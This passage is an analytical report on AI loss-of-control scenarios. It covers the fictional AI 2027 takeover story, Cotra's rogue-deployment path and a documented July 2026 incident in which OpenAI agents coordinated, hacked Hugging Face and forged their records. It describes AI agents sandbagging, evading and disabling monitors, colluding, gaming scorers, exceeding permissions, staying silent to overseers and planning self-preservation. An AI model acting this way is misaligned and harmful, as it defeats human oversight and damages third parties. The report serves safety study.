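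More time helps only if people notice the problem and still want to stop it. In Christiano's longer story, the reports stay good, and in Critch's, goods keep getting cheaper. Davidson found the threat more convincing after trying to build the best case for it. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Most choose AI systems that play down the risks. Some careful people keep asking for honest advice and invest to preserve their influence, but they are a shrinking minority, so extra years don't help.

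Better measurement could give an earlier warning than wages would. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track who creates widely read or watched material, and how complex new laws are. Christiano's argument about measurement also applies to these figures. If the law capped the share of decisions made by AI, companies could pay people to approve decisions without reading them, which would improve the figure without changing anything else.

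Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. A country that adopted them while others did not would give up growth, and the strongest economies might become those whose people had the least power. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control. They also quote a 2024 essay in which Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, though this is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

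*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Political opposition or a war could interrupt that progress. But a pause late in the process might achieve less than people hoped. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, so too few people might be left who could take the work back.

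## A scenario of takeover by an AI company's own agents

People could also lose control much faster, starting inside one company. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose AI agents take over its research during 2027. By the end of that year, people have probably lost their last chance to control the future, and hardly anyone realises it.

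Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*. The story found a wide audience. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a single committee vote, so the story shows fairly clearly what a repair would depend on.

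### How the agents take over the research

OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research, so that each can help build a more capable one, which then speeds up the research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power) 50% faster. In January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace. Tests suggest that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February.

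Agent-3 arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers would if each worked 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is just one part of research. By June there are 250,000 copies, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. The human researchers work longer and longer hours, and the agents make another week of progress every night while they sleep. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast, so that each does about a year's worth of human thinking every week.

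People need several days to verify what Agent-3 produces in one day, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 help monitor Agent-3, and later has Agent-3 monitor Agent-4. The newer models also reason by passing themselves long strings of numbers instead of English text. These strings carry far more information than words, but people can't read them, and Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's.

Nobody at OpenBrain chooses these models' goals. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where someone can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. After this training, Agent-3 is eager to look good but isn't plotting anything. Agent-4 has its own goals, roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it knows that OpenBrain wants something else. It still does most of its work as instructed, but it holds back on the small part of alignment research that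 might expose it, and it plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's safety team finds three clues that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, when noise should make a model worse unless it has been deliberately underperforming. Detectors that look inside Agent-4 for signs of deception keep going off, though they also give false alarms. And when researchers deliberately build misaligned models, OpenBrain's methods fail to correct them. None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The team writes a memo, someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the government joins OpenBrain's leaders on an Oversight Committee. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, and Agent-4 can do about four years of thinking in each month the committee deliberates.

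### One vote and two endings

In what Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, and the warning signs disappear. By November Agent-4 has designed Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 and uses its older models to monitor them, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far too weak to do this and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving officials excellent advice. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, also misaligned, settle their rivalry by designing a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

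In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is six to four for slowing down. OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so that they have to write to one another in English. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, a lie simple enough to tell without conferring. When the researchers press for details, the isolated copies contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read a model's internal workings and had hidden this so that it could use the discovery to align the next model to itself.

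OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to Agent-3, and builds a model called Safer-1 that reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, and it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, but people can read its plans. OpenBrain can now see what each training method produces, so it tries many and discards the failures. By January 2028 it has an aligned model, Safer-2, and by April a superintelligent one, Safer-4.

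The table sets the two endings against the five conditions for repair.

| Condition | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | Yes, until quick fixes remove the signs | Yes |
| People keep the power to act | Until about December 2027 | Yes |
| Investigators find the cause | No | Yes, by questioning isolated copies |
| The fix reaches every system | No, Agent-4 stays in use | At OpenBrain, but not in China |
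| The fix holds for the next system | No, Agent-4 designs it | Apparently, though people can't check |

The committees in the two endings have the same evidence, and two members changing sides would reverse either vote. In the race ending, the power to act is among the last things people lose. They could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December 2027, but it makes sure they never see a reason to.

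The repair in the slowdown ending depends on advantages that a real company might lack. Every copy of Agent-4 runs on OpenBrain's own machines, and OpenBrain has a usable older model, Agent-3, that isn't scheming. OpenBrain also starts with a lead over its rivals, but the repair uses up all of it. To get ahead again, OpenBrain needs the president to shut down the five next-largest American AI projects and sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

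Even then the repair is partial. DeepCent's model stays misaligned and privately offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. People survive because Safer-4 is aligned and is the stronger of the two. But AI systems produced most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the alignment team knows that if it has misjudged the model, it will find out too late. The slowdown ending therefore still includes a first critical try, which happens to succeed. It also leaves a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials in control of the AI systems.

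Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote a second ending from the same starting point, following the course they thought most likely to leave people in control. They don't recommend either course. So the second ending isn't evidence that a few months of caution would be enough.

### Agents that the company doesn't know about

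OpenBrain always knows roughly how many copies of Agent-4 it is running, but Ajeya Cotra worries about copies that no person started. She helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Researchers in that field use the term "rogue deployment" for a group of AI agents running without their developer's knowledge or outside its safeguards.

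In August 2026 Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Platformer reported. She wasn't giving a probability. She meant that the agents had gone a long way down one particular path, which she described at length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Agents working on an ordinary assignment break into their company's systems and gain an employee's permissions. They start perhaps 100, 1,000 or 10,000 more agents and switch off the monitoring.
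2. The new agents have no budget to run out of and no task except helping the first group. They may read staff messages to see whether anyone suspects them, and interfere with logs and security tools.
3. The company finishes training a new model every few weeks. The rogue agents tell each one how to join them, or corrupt its training data so that it favours them.
4. The company is meanwhile handing its research to AI systems as fast as it can, so the rogue agents gain more and more influence over what it builds.
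5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's models, which gives whoever steers the company power over them too.

Cotra thinks agents may already be able to take the first step. If not, she expects them to be able to within about six months unless companies dramatically improve their security. METR had found something similar before the attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they use internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Nobody has observed the later steps, so the case for them rests on argument.

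In *AI 2027* the safety team notices the problem and loses a vote, but on Cotra's path the company might never receive a memo to vote on. If OpenBrain had 1,000 unknown agents alongside its 300,000 known ones, the unknown ones would be about a third of one per cent of the total. Investigators would need AI systems to read the records for them, as Cotra's own team did, and the rogue agents could plant instructions in those records. A misleading answer might not stand out, because honest agents often make careless mistakes. Replacing the weights of every known copy would not be a complete fix, because the unknown copies would keep running.

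Cotra accepts that slower AI progress would give people more chances to find such a group, but she doubts that this would be enough. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. If a company has a 10% chance each month of discovering the rogue agents, only 8% of such groups would still be hidden after two years (0.9²⁴). If instead the group recruits better models and so halves the monthly chance every three months, 54% would still be hidden after two years, and hardly any of those would ever be found. Most of the discoveries would happen in the first six months.

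### How fast the research could go

The main doubt about *AI 2027* has always been how quickly its events unfold. FutureSearch, whose forecasters adapted the models behind the scenario before publication, expected superhuman coders to arrive later. They cited research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial priorities, and government intervention. A year later, they found many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality.

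The scenario's 300,000 superhuman researchers each think 50 times as fast as a person, but they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times as fast because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Overall progress speeds up by less, since about half of it has come from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If agents speed up only the algorithms, by a factor of m, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (m + 1)/2, which is 5.5 when m is 10.

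A high speed also doesn't show how far the research will get. If ordinary researchers would have reached physical limits after another five to ten years, agents working 100 times as fast would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the main stretch of their story could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than they described.

A slower pace would help with repair. If events after September 2027 took five times as long, OpenBrain would have ten months rather than two between catching Agent-4 and deploying Agent-5, and DeepCent would need about ten months to catch up. Human investigators would still work at the same speed, so they could do five times as much before OpenBrain lost its lead.

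Patel thinks recursive self-improvement may not get fully under way until the 2030s, and Cotra is also very uncertain about when it will. Cotra's scenario depends less on speed than the one in *AI 2027*, because a hidden group of agents could wait.

### Whether the copies would share an aim

Both accounts require the agents to want roughly the same thing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have, and present Agent-4's goals as one specific guess. They suppose that individual copies don't mind being shut down, since that happens to them constantly, but that the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company tries to survive even though any employee can leave. They argue that surviving and growing helps a group get whatever else it wants, and that groups that don't try to survive and grow tend to be outcompeted.

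Patel finds shared motives easy to believe in after the July attack. The agents came from the same model, had nearly the same instructions and had learned in training to cooperate, so he describes them as "like one guy, really". Cotra adds that they would risk failing their own task only if this would help the others a great deal.

That is good evidence that copies in the same situation will act alike, but weaker evidence for a lasting hidden aim. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test that all of them faced. A newly trained model would face no such test, so it would have no obvious reason to join. Cotra answers that a rogue group could gradually become devoted to keeping itself going, because groups that did would be the ones still running. This is possible, but it seems to be the least supported part of her argument.

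The rogue agents would also face their own alignment problem. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 knows little at first about how to give its successor the right goals, and it needs 300,000 superhuman researchers to work it out. A hidden group of 1,000 would have far less research capacity. But partial success might be enough if new models only had to keep quiet about what they saw.

The scenario also assumes that the models have stopped reasoning in English. Its authors wrote that if the models kept doing so, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the summer of 2026, investigators could still read the agents' reasoning in English, although Cotra added "for now".

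### Whether anyone outside would notice

For most of *AI 2027* the public knows very little, and its first warning comes from a leak. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't see them either, because OpenBrain promised to share only models it was about to deploy outside the company.

Early in 2026, the scenario seemed to assume too much secrecy. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, commented that the public seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. But when Patel later interviewed Cotra, he said that Anthropic's staff had been using Fable, then the best model available to the public, since February, and concluded that outsiders were about six months behind.

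The July attack became public partly by luck. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. A rogue deployment that stayed on its own company's servers would have no outside victim to report it. Outside investigators might miss it too. Cotra's team used an OpenAI model to read the agents' records, and Platformer reported that the team wasn't confident it would have caught that model lying.

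### The forecasts and the record so far

When the story appeared, its authors considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive. But Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the group's medians, the dates by which each member thought it as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Those dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In February 2026 the group estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the estimate at 70–90% by August.

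The August forecast partly uses a simple formula. Suppose AI now makes programmers u times as fast, the gain (u − 1) doubles every D months, and an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait in months is then

D × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2 and D = 5, which give 21 months, or spring 2028. The wait would be 33 months if u is 1.2, or 15 months if the gain doubles every 3.6 months instead of every five. The answer therefore depends a good deal on quantities that nobody has measured well. The group's full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and one of its three forecasters lowered this to 60% because 70% felt too confident. The group also changed its model to include the time needed to retrain AI models with new methods, which makes a very fast jump to superintelligence less likely. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately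 slows the work down, although the group now urges governments to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit the scenario unevenly, as AI Futures Project has documented.

| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
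| Leading US company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The scenario predicted AI coding in early 2026 well but misjudged how much attention the public would pay to AI. It also overestimated how secure AI companies would be. In the scenario, OpenBrain is well protected against criminals and its own staff by mid-2026, but the group judged in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against its own AI agents.

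The scenario's 2026 includes nothing like the July attack. Agent-4 is careful, and the evidence against it in September 2027 is circumstantial. The agents in the real attack were much weaker and much easier to notice. Cotra says that they barely thought about people, and that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut down the ones that gained control of a computing cluster because their activity was so conspicuous. Companies have therefore had an earlier and clearer warning than OpenBrain got. But a real company might have a lead of only a few weeks in which to act on it, whereas OpenBrain used up a two-month lead on its repair.

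## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. By the stricter definitions this wasn't a loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. But it is probably the best-documented case so far of a company trying to repair a failure that involved many AI agents at once.

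### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI wanted to measure how dangerous its models could be, so it ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products.

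According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On 8 July, a stuck agent found that it could leave messages in a service the agents shared for installing software, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and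 had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

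METR had an AI model sort through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
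| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, so the older agent shared all its notes. The new agent then began assigning work. It asked some agents to look for ways to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version. Others worked on altering their own records or tampering with the scoring. While it was active, the new agent issued about 10% of all assignments, and the recipients often delegated further. METR sampled 30 agents, nine of which had received work traceable to the new agent.

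The group also developed rules. Shared files had owners, and an agent could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from acting. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing messages with cryptographic keys. The rules worked unevenly. When one team's shared file disappeared, an agent looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, received none and went ahead with a riskier plan.

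On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly switched to attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

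Most of the conditions Drexler associates with easy collusion were present. The agents had nearly identical weights, dealt with each other repeatedly and could talk freely. OpenAI had intended something closer to the isolation he recommends, so the attack is evidence that such isolation is hard to maintain against capable agents, though it doesn't show how well better-built isolation would work.

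### Agents that risked failing for the group

An agent normally learns nothing about how the scorer works, because it stops running once it submits an answer. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board while the scorer checked their work. If the program malfunctioned, it could make the agent fail, and the agent would no longer be running to benefit from anything the program reported. Other agents volunteered to crash the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If that didn't work, they could not restore the original.

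Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for volunteers with little budget left. They preferred agents that had already seen their flag. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to disqualify them. One recruit agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the information would "save hundreds", and the recruit appears to have given in. A different volunteer tried to force its own system to restart and never posted again. The others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

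This willingness had limits. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its score was too high. Poisoned agents also thought they had little chance of passing, so they had less to lose by volunteering than it might seem. But METR found that agents shared discoveries freely throughout, and saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

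### Why no agent told a human

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what was going on. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted a person. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. Others reported the problem to the message board, as if the board were in charge.

Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too, and concluded, "We should continue." A few refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents could also object to some actions and not others. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulating a person.

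Drexler hopes that one honest system will expose a conspiracy. None of the 1,200 agents made a report. If they had decided independently, this would suggest that each had less than a 0.25% chance of making one (0.9975¹²⁰⁰ is about 5%). But they were mostly copies of one model in similar situations, so their silence is closer to one observation than to 1,200. They also had no obvious way to report and nothing to gain from it. Developers could change both, and it would be worth finding out how much difference that makes.

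### What OpenAI noticed before 8 July

The July message board had a predecessor. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file it needed. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents found such notes and began trading requests and methods. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using what they had learned from one another. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and getting online.

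On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

People at OpenAI had noticed the failure about six weeks before the agents set up the July board, and again eleven days before. This technically met the first condition for repair, that somebody notices, but it did little good because the news didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could act on it.

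On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI then brought a rebuilt version online, which happened to erase all the messages. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

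OpenAI allowed the tests to restart on 7 July. Shortly after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that evening they were exchanging messages through the rebuilt service.

This repair failed mainly on the third condition, finding the cause. The responders had closed a hole but hadn't found out why the agents kept looking for holes. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data they weren't supposed to. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Erasing the board removed the messages but didn't change the model's weights, so the agents started again with the same habits.

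### From 13 July to the shutdown

The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR thinks an outside process killed them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July. One of them took the resulting error as a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

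Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attackers had affected its data. It didn't yet know that the attackers were its own agents, some of which were still at work inside OpenAI.

From 13 July those agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. By 19 July they had gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. Agents running on a different unreleased model also used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator rights over the shared service. An alert that day finally set off a wider investigation. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised what had happened. It told the public on 21 July.

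Discovery took nine days from the first successful intrusion into Hugging Face. It also depended on the agents attacking OpenAI itself, which they did not need to do to attack Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them with the break-in.

The response was fast once it began. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders took only hours on 20 July to disable 311 storage areas that agents used for messages and delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company had reported shutting down everything that ran on the main model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. OpenAI needed nine days to reach every copy, even on its own servers, because it first had to find them all.

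People kept the power to act throughout, so the second condition held easily. The incident was a weak test of that condition, though, because the agents were trying to pass an exam and put little effort into surviving a human response.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and paused some training of its next models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test systems and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The training changes address the cause that the early July repair missed.

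The company also expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write before they act, and now requires it for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the message board's early pace, agents would post about 200 messages in those 30 minutes.

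OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this attack, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one. On 27 June, staff did receive an alert but let the run continue, so the rule about when to pause a run may matter more than better monitoring.

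In another experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, and the measure is easy to apply. With tens of thousands of agents running, however, a few could still attempt an attack even after a hundredfold reduction, and in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main board.

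No one knows whether these repairs will hold against the next, more capable system. The main evidence so far is discouraging, since the fix of 5–6 July failed within about two days against a model of the same generation. But that fix addressed one vulnerability in one service, and the later repairs are much broader.

### How the investigation worked and what it could miss

Three outsiders investigated the agents' behaviour: Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

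The original plan was for two days. At that point the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The third visit raised the total to about 1,300, and the investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in altering some of their own records. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely source.

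Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading at the speed Epoch AI assumes for human thought would need more than 40 working years to read them all. The team therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

These assistants were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another assistant to review that case, it suggested that the third assistant might have overstated the problem, because the change had been approved on the message board. METR warns that its account may be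 too charitable to the agents, or may overstate how well they coordinated.

Agents also altered the records, faking actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A successful forgery might leave no trace. METR thinks it would probably have seen some half-successful attempts if agents had managed one, which seems reasonable but doesn't rule out undetected forgeries.

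OpenAI had locked away the main model, so the investigators also couldn't run it or replay the failure under different conditions. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or anything after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR adds that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting investigators in.

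### Disagreement over what the attack shows

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ in emphasis. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and says that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. In its technical report, it says only that they "could" have, and describes an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

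The word "outlier" is hard to defend. The three ingredients weren't independent, because a persistent agent with an impossible task keeps searching, which makes it more likely to find the board. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. And the agents that joined in on 19 July ran on a different model.

Poor engineering explains much of the attack. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials and ran no monitor on their reasoning during this test. Its staff twice saw the warning signs and let the work continue. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the company's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Ordinary precautions might well have prevented the attack, but this is only partly reassuring, because one of the best-resourced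 AI companies in the world hadn't taken them.

The attack can also be seen as over-eager test-taking. The agents were mostly trying to get a good score, and METR's evidence doesn't suggest that they wanted power for its own sake or meant to harm people. OpenAI classifies much of the behaviour as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. That motive is less sinister, but the agents still broke into a company's servers. Some agents' motives also drifted. OpenAI found that they had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

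Cotra considers the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last clear one. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and she expects that later groups could hide much better. Companies might also remove the visible symptoms without solving the underlying problem. Her claim about hiding is well supported, since agents had already learned to fake records and would only have needed a reason to deceive human readers with them. Her suggestion that this may be the last clear warning is less certain, because that depends largely on whether people can still read what models are thinking.

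More optimistic people can point out that the failure was survivable and that outsiders got to study it within weeks, though getting the details took some pressure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack in July, while the company promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI published its report five weeks after admitting its part.

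A warning like this attack is useful only if it changes what people do. OpenAI changed a lot in response, even though doing so set back its research. Early signs of change were weaker outside the company, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

### Incidents at other companies

Earlier warnings included METR's May 2026 assessment of the agents inside four AI companies. According to URIBurner's summary of that assessment, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR analysed 44 documented misalignment incidents. The summary also reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios.

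Whether an 80% catch rate is good enough depends on what the company does after a catch. If agents make ten independent attempts at something forbidden, the monitor will almost certainly catch at least one, but there is an 89% chance that it will also miss at least one. A company would be fairly safe if it stopped everything and investigated after the first catch, but not if it dealt with each catch separately, which is roughly what OpenAI did in May and June.

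Anthropic has disclosed that its agents, like OpenAI's, escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. So the July attack was unusual mostly in its scale and in how much people found out about it.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to mid-July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the 186-page report treats this risk separately from automated AI research and from chemical and biological weapons.

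## Stopping AI systems that are already out of control

In July 2026 OpenAI controlled the computers its agents ran on, and it still needed nine days to reach every copy. Nobody has yet had to stop a large number of AI systems running on other people's computers in many countries. Gruetzemacher divides that job into two parts. People would first have to contain the systems by cutting them off from the computers, networks or power they need, and then neutralise them so that they can't start again once the networks and power come back. Containment without neutralisation only delays the problem, and people would still go through the full disruption of a shutdown.

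### How a small remnant can grow back

Suppose a million copies of a model are running outside anyone's control, and people remove 99.9% of them. If the remaining 1,000 can keep doubling their number, there will be 1,024,000 after ten doublings, slightly more than before.

| Share removed | Copies left | Doublings needed to reach a million again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 6.6 |
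| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 13.3 |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 19.9 |

Cutting the number of surviving copies by another factor of ten means they need only 3.3 more doublings to recover their numbers. If they double every week, that takes about 23 days.

People's ability to keep removing copies therefore matters more than the size of the first purge. If they find and remove 60% of the copies after every doubling, each round leaves 80% of the previous number (2 × 0.4), and a population of a million dies out after about 62 rounds. If they remove only 40%, the population grows by a fifth each round. A modest ability to keep finding copies could work better than a large one-off shutdown, provided the copies don't get better at hiding.

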